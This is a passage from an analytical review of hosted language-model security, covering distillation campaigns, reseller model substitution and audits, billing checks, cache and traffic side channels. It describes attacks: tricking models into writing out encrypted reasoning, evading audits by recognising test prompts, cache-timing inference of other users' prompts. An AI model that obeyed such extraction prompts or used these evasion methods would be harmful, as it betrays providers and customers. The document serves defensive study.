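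Copying and reselling can also be the same activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a later Anthropic report that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 accounts, or about 56 requests per account. A detector that looks for unnatural questions would flag few of these requests, because they came from real customers.

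Providers have information that the benchmark's detectors lack. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Providers may therefore be able to spot copying even though text-only detectors fail. Testing detection across accounts would require a provider's records, or a benchmark that simulates many accounts and includes innocent customers of the same reseller.

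### The US government's advisory

Those warning signs come from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

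Outsiders can check some of the advisory's details against public release dates, and at least one doesn't match. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so the dates as printed cannot be right. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

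The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security, they also suggest sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The evidence that altering answers works is poor, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies already check the quality of what they receive to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly suspected customer could also pay for one model and get another, which Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity rules out.

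### Protecting the model's reasoning

Providers have put much of their effort into hiding their models' reasoning, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out. As Tom's Hardware explains, OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next request. In July 2026, copiers took blocks from one conversation and got a model in another to reveal their contents by asking it to write them out. They did this without breaking the encryption, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

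The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern over two days from more than 4,000 users, an average of at most four requests per user. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together. It did not say how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

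OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often the company's own simulated attacks succeeded. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The attacks adapted to the system's responses, which makes this a better test than most, but OpenAI ran it itself. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures cannot show how much of the drop came from the safeguards.

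Safeguards that let a few attempts through are more useful against copying than against jailbreaks, because a copier needs thousands of examples while a jailbreaker may need only one success. If July's 16,000 requests had succeeded at the rates in OpenAI's main test, the copiers would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards and about 32 under the new ones.

However, the visible answers are still available and useful for training. OpenAI trained two versions of the same model, one on the exact reasoning and the other on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only with the most computing power tested, and behind with less.

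### Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It is an estimate about real copiers, unlike OpenAI's success rates.

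Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, though, so its figures would not distinguish a copier who had learned to avoid detection from one who had given up. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure covers only Anthropic's own platform, so copiers may also have moved to other providers. Anthropic admits it does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

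The defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its filters below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million legitimate ones. Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so a customer may pay for an answer it never receives.

Outsiders can check whether a particular attack still works, though they cannot check the percentages. Tom's Hardware describes independent researchers who tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. They passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the providers acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer make the attack work. Anthropic's help pages say that, on four recent models, only the account that created a block of reasoning,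 or a linked account, can use it. Customers could test that more simply, with two unlinked accounts.

These figures don't show how much ability the copiers gained. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the gain depends partly on how many answers a copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A count of exchanges doesn't measure that computing power.

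### Is distillation ordinary practice?

Moonshot denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, and that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Some people in the industry think the alarm over distillation is overdone. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by a developer of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argues that distillation is a standard technique and that doing it with closed services has always been a grey area. For Olmo, Ai2 distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and for its latest Nemotron models, Nvidia distilled largely from Chinese models that anyone can download. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology,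 he began his answer, "Generally AI companies distill".

The accusers accept part of this argument. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but objects to competitors doing it secretly and against its terms. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes the offence as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. The government's advisory is less precise about this distinction. It includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although anyone can download that model from OpenAI.

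Distillation is common, which makes copying technically harder to stop, though it does not excuse creating thousands of fraudulent accounts. According to CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, OpenAI and others sell tools that let business customers distil their models. An authorised customer and a copier may therefore send the same questions and receive the same answers. To tell them apart, the provider has to know who is asking, and a reseller can hide that.

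## Can a customer check which model answered and what was billed?

A reseller can hide the customer's identity from the provider, and can also hide from the customer which model answers. For each request, the construction company receives an answer, a model name and a token count, all of which the reseller controls. A provider that sells directly to customers has the same control over what they receive.

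Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity sets two conditions that the customer would have to verify for every request. The service's range of possible answers must stay close to that of the contracted model, and the charge must match the tokens used. Answers include any reasoning hidden from the customer, so a provider breaks the first condition if it makes the model write pointless hidden reasoning, and the second if it overstates how much the model wrote.

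A customer cannot detect either breach from a single answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the first condition concerns the whole range of possible answers, and the customer sees only one. If the assistant correctly answers that the roof warranty runs out in March 2031, that sentence could have come from the contracted model or from one at a tenth of the price. If the bill lists 3,000 reasoning tokens for the answer, the customer cannot tell from the sentence whether the model wrote 3,000 or 1,000.

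### Comparing many answers

A customer can test whether a service used the model it claims by comparing many of its answers with those from a trusted copy of that model. In the method described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the service, then the same number from the trusted copy, using the same settings.

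The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets are. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages this count over pairs within the trusted set (A), over pairs within the service's set (B), and over mixed pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance is

A + B − 2C

If both sets come from the same model, mixed pairs (one item from each set) are as similar as pairs within a set, and the distance is close to zero. If pairs within each set share 12 tokens on average but mixed pairs share only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

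Two sets of answers from the same model still differ a little, so the auditor has to know how much distance chance can produce. One way to estimate this is to shuffle all the answers into two new sets, measure the distance again, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the original distance.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models altered in known ways, for example by quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to cut running costs. In the median case, the test caught the alteration 77.4% of the time. It did much worse on the mildest quantisation.

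A study in summer 2024 tested 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one company. The endpoints came from nine companies and served four versions of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's model, whichever of two common levels of precision Meta's model was run at. The test had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so less than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than $1.

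Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, as the paper discloses.)

### Audits of resellers

Only the provider has a trusted copy of a closed model, but an auditor can buy reference answers from the official service. Zhang and colleagues did this to test eight models at each of three of the shadow APIs they had identified. They used model equality testing and LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small model anyone can download.

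The 45.83% probably overstates the amount of cheating. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which would rarely save a reseller money. The tool's error rate is also in dispute. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate on three honest endpoints they set up themselves, but *KBF*, which proposes a rival method, reports that the same tool wrongly flagged 5 of 16.

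A reseller can run the correct model and still give worse answers than the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. That would break the first condition without any substitution of the model.

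*KBF* instead asks for obscure numbers at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge, and keeps the questions to which the official service gives the same reply every time, even if the reply is wrong. For example, a model might always give the same wrong year for the opening of a small bridge, a mistake that another model is unlikely to make. The auditor then asks the official service the same questions again to measure how often its replies differ from the stored ones. A reseller fails only if its replies differ more often than this inconsistency could explain.

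In tests on 16 production endpoints, *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions that might benefit a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. With so few controls, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. A later run with newer models raised no false alarms in 28 controls, which lowers that 17% rate to about 10%. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

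The seven endpoints that *KBF* flagged in its field test varied in how suspicious they were. Two were close to the threshold. At the other extreme, replies from one reseller's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored replies 47.9% of the time, while the official service's own replies were inconsistent 4.3% of the time.

A low price is a reason to check a reseller, but a high price does not rule out problems. Wu and colleagues flagged 7 of 10 resellers that undercut the official price and 2 of 10 that did not. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. *KBF* compared seven platforms that each sold the same Claude models at two prices. It flagged the cheaper Opus on five platforms and the more expensive Opus on one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but with only 24 endpoints they could have missed a weak or moderate link.

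Audit results can also go out of date quickly. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 reseller-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

### Why a difference need not mean fraud

These tests can show that a service's answers differ from the reference, but not why. Identical models can give slightly different answers on different hardware. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off the random choice of words and sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly.

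A provider may also send requests to another version of a model when the usual one is busy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents the IRIS audit method, lists misconfiguration as another possible cause. Wu and colleagues add that a reseller may store and reuse answers, or switch to a backup model the customer has agreed to.

Audit methods differ in which changes they flag. *KBF* reports 30 trials on honest endpoints that varied the role instructions, the randomness setting and the documents in the prompt. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 29 of them, IRIS in 6 and *KBF* in none. The paper counts all these alarms as false, which is fair if the customer only wants to know whether the model is the same. But a reseller that secretly adds instructions does change the answers, and a customer might well want an alarm for that. Model equality testing is therefore better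 for detecting changes in the answers, and *KBF* for checking only the model.

A contract could settle much of this by naming the model version, its precision and any permitted backup. An unexplained difference would then be much easier to dispute. Zhou and colleagues assume in their definition that the parties have agreed how to measure the distance between answers, but in 2024 only two of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit disclosed changes that could affect their output.

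### When only some requests go to a substitute

A careful cheat substitutes only some of the requests. If a share *s* of requests goes to the substitute at random, the chance that an audit of *n* requests meets no substitute at all is

(1 − s)^n

If each request has a 10% chance of being answered by a substitute model, the chance that a 20-request audit receives no substituted answers is 0.9^20, or about 12%. An audit of 29 requests would reduce it below 5%. But an audit that receives a substituted answer may not detect it, because a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. On average, the 20-request audit would contain 18 genuine answers and two substituted ones, and the auditor would not know which two.

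Wu and colleagues simulated larger audits by mixing recorded answers from the advertised model with answers from cheaper ones. Each audit had up to 125 answers, from 25 questions asked five times each. The table shows how often their test flagged the mixture.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
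| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

So a reseller could send a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and almost always pass. The real detection rates are probably lower than those in the table, because the researchers chose questions that these same substitutes tended to get wrong.

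Other methods have similar limits. *KBF* needed two rounds of questions to reach 95% detection, and the substitute had to handle a minimum share of requests, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the pair of models. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantised version of it. When the quantised version supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest service.

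*API-TAIL* (2026) reports that some tests have no statistical power with 200 requests when 10% of responses come from a substitute model, once the tests allow for differences between honest services. Its method looks for individual responses that would be very unusual for the advertised model, instead of comparing averages. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs a copy of the model to score the responses locally.

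These audits can still limit how much a reseller earns by substituting a cheaper model. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, replacing every answer saves 90% of the cost, while replacing one in ten saves only 9%. A reseller that replaces too few answers to be detected gives up most of the profit.

### A provider that recognises the audit

A dishonest provider can also serve the real model only when it detects an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends any match to the real model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor who uses those questions sees only the real model's answers, so a thousand queries are no more likely to expose the substitution than twenty.

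A provider can easily spot model equality testing, since few ordinary customers ask the same 25 questions ten times each. *KBF* can generate new questions for each audit and have a language model reword them as ordinary requests. It still caught every substitution tested with the reworded questions, but it does not claim security against a provider that recognises them perfectly.

A substitute can also imitate the model it replaces. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that fine-tunes a weaker model to reproduce a stronger one's fingerprint, and note that their own tests cover neither evasion nor imitation. Most of the evidence for these audits comes from static attacks, in which the reseller doesn't try to disguise the substitute. In an adaptive test, researchers would give a simulated reseller the audit's code and let it decide which requests to answer with the advertised model.

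The construction company could make its audit harder to recognise by reusing questions its staff have asked and spreading them over several weeks. It would still need reference answers from the official service, and the comparison would take longer.

### Checking the bill

Checking the arithmetic of a bill is simple. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculated what each of ten resellers should have charged for a set of test questions:

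expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

Input, cached and output are numbers of tokens. Cached tokens come from the beginning of a prompt that the service has already stored, and it may charge less for them. For GPT-4o, eight resellers charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too much ($11.09 instead of $6.81).

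A bill can pass this test and still be wrong, because the calculation uses the token counts that the reseller reports. One reseller charged exactly the expected $8.50 but reported 365,097 output tokens for questions on which the official service used 201,060. The reseller may have overstated the count, or the model it used may have written more. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six resellers. The charges matched the reported usage to the cent at all six, including one that reported a large surplus of input tokens, so the counts are a bigger concern for customers than the arithmetic.

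A customer can check the input token count by sending the same request to the official service, as Wu and colleagues did. The customer can also recount the visible output tokens if the software that splits text into tokens is public. Neither check helps when the provider counts correctly but secretly makes the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* tested five ways of doing this, and each made answers more than ten times longer on average with little loss of accuracy.

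The same paper offers a way to detect such padding. The auditor sends a question twice, the second time adding a request for a longer answer. An honest service's answer grows a lot, but the answer grows much less if the service was already pushing the model to write at length. On four open models, the method detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with false alarms below 2%.

It also flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Nobody outside those services knows what caused the flags, and a provider might have told its model to be thorough because it thought customers would like the results. The paper counts any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as an attack, whatever the motive. That is reasonable from the point of view of customers, who pay for the extra text either way.

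### What a cooperating provider could prove

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can send evidence with its answers. Zhou and colleagues describe three systems for this, all of which need the provider's cooperation.

TOPLOC has the provider send a compact summary of the model's intermediate calculations. A verifier repeats the calculations and compares the results, allowing for small differences between machines. This can reveal a change in the model, the prompt or the precision. But the verifier must run the same model, so a customer of a closed model would need an auditor whom the provider trusts with a copy.

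zkLLM avoids that problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the provider did a calculation correctly without revealing the model's parameters. It works for models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes less than 15 minutes per proof. That is fast progress, given that an earlier system cited by Gao and colleagues needed 41 minutes for one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters. It is still slow for a document assistant. If each answer needed one 15-minute proof, a hundred answers would take 25 hours.

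The proof shows that an answer came from a particular set of parameters, but it cannot show that those parameters belong to the advertised model. The customer can at least confirm that the provider keeps using the same set.

CoIn audits the billing of hidden reasoning. The provider commits to a list of reasoning tokens in a form that lets an auditor check the number of tokens and inspect a few without reading the rest. The auditor also checks whether the inspected parts are relevant to the answer. CoIn's best reported detection rate is 94.7%, but CoIn cannot prove that the reasoning was necessary. *Token Inflation* found that dishonest providers can exploit weaknesses in the evidence that CoIn and similar audits rely on.

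*DiFR* (2025) proposes checking an answer token by token instead of collecting hundreds of answers. A model's random choices come from a starting number called a seed, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed, the verifier's copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens. Like TOPLOC, DiFR requires the verifier to have a copy of the model.

*IMMACULATE* has an auditor verify only a small random sample of requests, because a provider gains little unless it cheats on a good share of them. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and every check is conclusive, 29 random checks will catch it about 95% of the time. The formula is the same as for mixed routing, but here one bad answer is enough to catch the provider. Sampling works only if the provider must commit to its answer before it learns whether the auditor will check it. Otherwise it could be honest only on the checked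 requests.

Trusted execution environments could also confirm which model is running, but only if the provider offers them. Whichever method is used to prove the provider's calculation, a reseller can still edit the answer afterwards. Wu and colleagues point out that a digital signature from the provider would let the customer detect such edits.

### Closed models and hidden reasoning

An audit of a closed model can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest provider, because the reference answers come from the provider's own service. If the provider moves everyone to a cheaper version, the reference answers change too, and the customer's answers still match them. A customer can compare new answers with saved ones, which may reveal that something has changed but not whether the original service was the one promised.

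Hidden reasoning is harder still to check, because the customer has no text to recount. If an answer has 300 visible tokens and the bill lists another 3,000 for reasoning, the customer can verify only 9% of the billed output tokens. *IMMACULATE* notes that a false token count leaves no trace in the answer, so an auditor using the ordinary interface has nothing to test. Comparing a reseller's counts with the official service's can reveal a large overcount, but only if the official counts are accurate.

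*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) aims to detect a substituted model using only the short summary of its reasoning that some services show. Even if that works well, a summary does not reveal how many tokens the model used to produce the full reasoning.

A fixed price per answer would remove the need to count hidden tokens. But the provider would then earn more by cutting the reasoning short, and the customer would have to check for worse answers instead of inflated bills.

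## Can other customers or network observers learn what a user asked?

Even an honest provider can leak what its customers ask, because their requests share machines and the answers cross networks that other people can watch. Another customer can time the service's replies to their own requests, and someone on the office Wi-Fi can record the size and timing of encrypted messages. Both can sometimes work out part of a user's text from these measurements without seeing it.

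### Why some answers start sooner

A prompt cache is a provider's store of intermediate results for the openings of recent prompts, often kept for a few minutes. The provider can reuse these results because, in most language models, the result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same thousand words have the same results for those words, whatever follows. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave customers a 90% discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models.

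Where customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply can confirm a guess about how somebody else's prompt begins.

### The 2024 audit

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 providers shared cached prompts between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The team timed 250 replies to prompts with this shared opening and 250 replies to completely new prompts, then checked whether the times differed by more than chance could explain. Two random prompts would almost never share a long opening by accident, so a clear difference meant that the provider was sharing its cache between the accounts.

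The audit detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, but in both cases the shared cache was for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as documented. At least nine providers had a cache, because DeepSeek documented one that the timing test did not detect.

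After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. *CacheSolidarity* lists more recent arrangements, in which OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace (a subdivision of an organisation) and Google by project. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, added separation as an option but leaves it off by default. Customers of a provider that uses vLLM therefore depend on the provider to turn it on.

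### Customers who share a reseller

In late 2025, Fahey tested whether these arrangements protect customers who share the account of a reseller, OpenRouter, which normally forwards requests under its own credentials. Fahey found no cache sharing between two accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly. Two OpenRouter customers shared a cache at all three providers, although at OpenAI only 4.8% of the test requests hit the other customer's cached text. The sharing stopped when the customers gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials.

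At Groq, the difference in response times was too small for the test to detect. The cache sharing was instead visible in the usage data attached to each response, which includes the number of input tokens read from the cache. Delaying cached responses to disguise them would not stop this leak.

OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted access. The study covers one reseller and one model per provider. Still, the construction company also uses a reseller, so it can't assume that the provider's separation protects it.

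### How much could an attacker read?

Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts in practice. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and every guess they sent entered the cache itself, which spoiled repeat measurements. (*CacheProbe* wrongly cites their audit as a demonstration of token-by-token recovery.)

Laboratory attacks have been more successful. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites two with success rates between 89% and 99%, which needed roughly 113 to 306 requests per token. At that rate, recovering a ten-token name and account number would take about 1,100 to 3,100 requests. But Gu and colleagues point out that one of these experiments had no network delay, cleared the cache between measurements and assumed the attacker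 knew what kind of prompt to expect.

The risk is greater when the attacker knows a template, such as a customer-support prompt in which only the name changes, and can try a list of names. *CacheSolidarity* found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and shrinks under heavy traffic. The effect of model size may not carry over to production services, since Gu and colleagues found no clear sign of it on Fireworks.

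### Separate caches and selective sharing

Providers already keep separate caches for different customers in production, and the direct tests in *CacheProbe* found no leak between accounts. Knowing about this separation doesn't help an attacker write better guesses, because no guess can match another customer's stored text. The OpenRouter result shows that the weak point is the decision about who counts as a customer.

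Keeping customers' caches separate means repeating some computation. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Gu and colleagues expected the slowdown to be small because different customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. How often they do depends on the traffic. In three data sets that Chu and colleagues examined, the rate of reuse between users was 9%, 25% and 63%.

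Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to recover some of the lost speed. It keeps new text private until a detector classifies it as harmless, then lets other customers reuse it. The detector uses fixed rules to find things like phone numbers, a small language model to check what the rules miss, and the service's own model to settle doubtful cases. In over 94% of trials, an attacker could not reliably tell whether a sensitive text was in the cache. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the added wait by up to 40.58% and raised the work the machines could handle by up to 2.66 times.

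The researchers ran all of these tests on their own server. Their simulated attacker could adjust its timing probes, but Zhou and colleagues note that the detector itself has not been tested against adaptive attacks. *CacheSolidarity* rebuilt SafeKV, whose code was not public, and found that it missed secrets in about 3% of prompts, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". The detector's categories mainly describe people and their devices, so it might treat a penalty clause in a construction contract as harmless unless the operator adds suitable keywords.

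SafeKV has a backup alarm that makes a stored text private again when its use looks suspicious. The alarm divides the number of customers who used the text by the number of times they used it. In one passage of the paper, the warning sign is a sudden high ratio, but in another it is a persistently low one. Fifty probes from one account give a ratio of about 0.02, while one probe from each of fifty accounts gives about 1. An attacker who knew which rule applied could choose the pattern less likely to trigger it, so this alarm particularly needs testing against attackers who adapt to it.

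CacheSolidarity tracks which customers reuse a stored text instead of examining its content. The first customer to send a prompt's opening becomes its owner. Once a second customer reuses that opening, the system flags the point where it ends, and only the owner can reuse the owner's stored text beyond that point. An attacker trying different names in a template therefore gets one guess. In real prompts, a language model acting as the attacker guessed the secret on the first try in 1.5% to 5% of cases. The system reused up to 70% more stored text than separate caches for each customer and responded up to 30% faster.

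CacheSolidarity can save more computing by switching off its protection when traffic is so heavy that cached and uncached replies take about the same time. This assumes that the attacker can only measure response times. On a service that reports cached tokens, as Groq did, the usage data would reveal a match even in heavy traffic. The designers tested the system on their own servers against an attacker who guesses names. They also consider an attacker who floods the service to switch the protection off, but they respond with an argument about the design and did not test this attack.

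### A rule that does not judge the text

Cryptographic software has a similar problem with timing. If a program takes slightly longer to decrypt a message with some keys than with others, anyone who times it can learn something about the key. Constant-time code takes the same steps and reads the same memory locations whatever the key is, which means nobody has to decide which keys are sensitive.

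Zhou and colleagues call for a comparable definition of isolation between tenants, one that does not rely on judging content. One way to write it is that a customer *a* must observe the same thing whatever the other customers have sent:

O_a(h) = O_a(h′)

Here *h* and *h′* are any two histories of the other customers' requests, and O_a is everything customer *a* can observe, including response times and reported usage. A tester could check the rule by sending the same requests from one account twice, changing what the other customers send between runs, and comparing the results.

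CacheSolidarity proves a limited version of this rule. The proof covers only which parts of a request match the cache, and it has two exceptions: a match on the first stored block and a correct first guess. Separate caches satisfy the rule for cache matches without exceptions, but not for response times in general, because the machine still processes customers' requests together and heavy use by one customer slows the others.

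Removing that effect would mean reserving machine time for each customer, which would lose much of the saving from sharing machines. A more practical rule might compare only histories in which the other customers send the same number of requests, of the same lengths, at the same times. This would allow a customer to learn that others are busy, but not what they are asking. The rule would also have to treat two people who use the same reseller as separate customers. Fahey suggests that resellers pass on an identifier for each user so that providers can keep their caches separate.

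### What message sizes reveal

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

Many services send an answer piece by piece so that the user can start reading before it is finished. If each token travels in its own message, an observer can work out each token's length. "The warranty ends in March" would appear as the lengths 3, 8, 4, 2, 5. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a language model can pick out the likely ones.

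Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used this method to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%. They demonstrated it on ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. Cloudflare, which also runs AI services, responded by adding text of random length to each message. Later that year, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* showed that the timing of messages can also reveal the topic.

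*Whisper Leak*, a study by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), then tested 28 models on commercial services. The researchers asked 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. If only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, the paper projects that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models.

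That projection is fragile. If the classifier finds a share *r* of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of its flags that are correct is

r / (r + 10,000 f)

Other figures in the paper imply that each test used about 2,340 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would have reduced the share of correct flags from 100% to about 4.5%, or one in 22. The leak is real, but the test was too small to show that an observer could search a whole country's traffic this accurately.

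### Padding and batching

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. The table shows how three remedies affected the attack on GPT-4o mini, where they worked poorly. A perfect classifier would score 100% and guessing about 46%.

| Remedy | Attack score | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | More data to send | Microsoft's production service |
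| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts | Simulated on recorded traffic |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | Simulated on recorded traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or apparently retrained the classifier on protected traffic, which makes this a basic adaptive test. They tested padding with only one of their three types of classifier, and another type did better with more training data. They judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they simulated, but the batch size matters. Two of Alibaba's models already sent about four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and at most 0.4% of the projected flags were correct.

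Padding does not hide the timing of replies. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models and tried to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code. Their classifier was right 67.4% of the time using the sizes and timing of the replies, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It was right 55.4% of the time using timing alone, which suggests how much would leak even if padding hid every size. Production services may leak less, because the researchers ran the models on their own machines, without other customers' traffic to blur the timing.

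The construction company could avoid most of this by having the assistant send each answer all at once, if its staff are willing to wait. An observer would still see roughly how long the answer was. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, the total volume of the reply was enough to identify the kind of task 37% of the time.

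## Can a customer hide data from the provider that runs the model?

Separate caches and padded messages keep outsiders from learning what a customer asks, but the provider can still read every prompt. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but an ordinary model can process only readable text, so the prompt is unencrypted in the machine's memory while the model processes it.

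The provider can run the model inside hardware that its own staff cannot look into, or compute on disguised data. If the provider does neither, the customer can remove the sensitive parts of a prompt before sending it.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's owner does not have. On recent AI servers it covers the main processor, the GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's calculations) and the links between them. Attestation lets a distant customer check such a machine before sending it anything. For the construction company's assistant, it could work like this:

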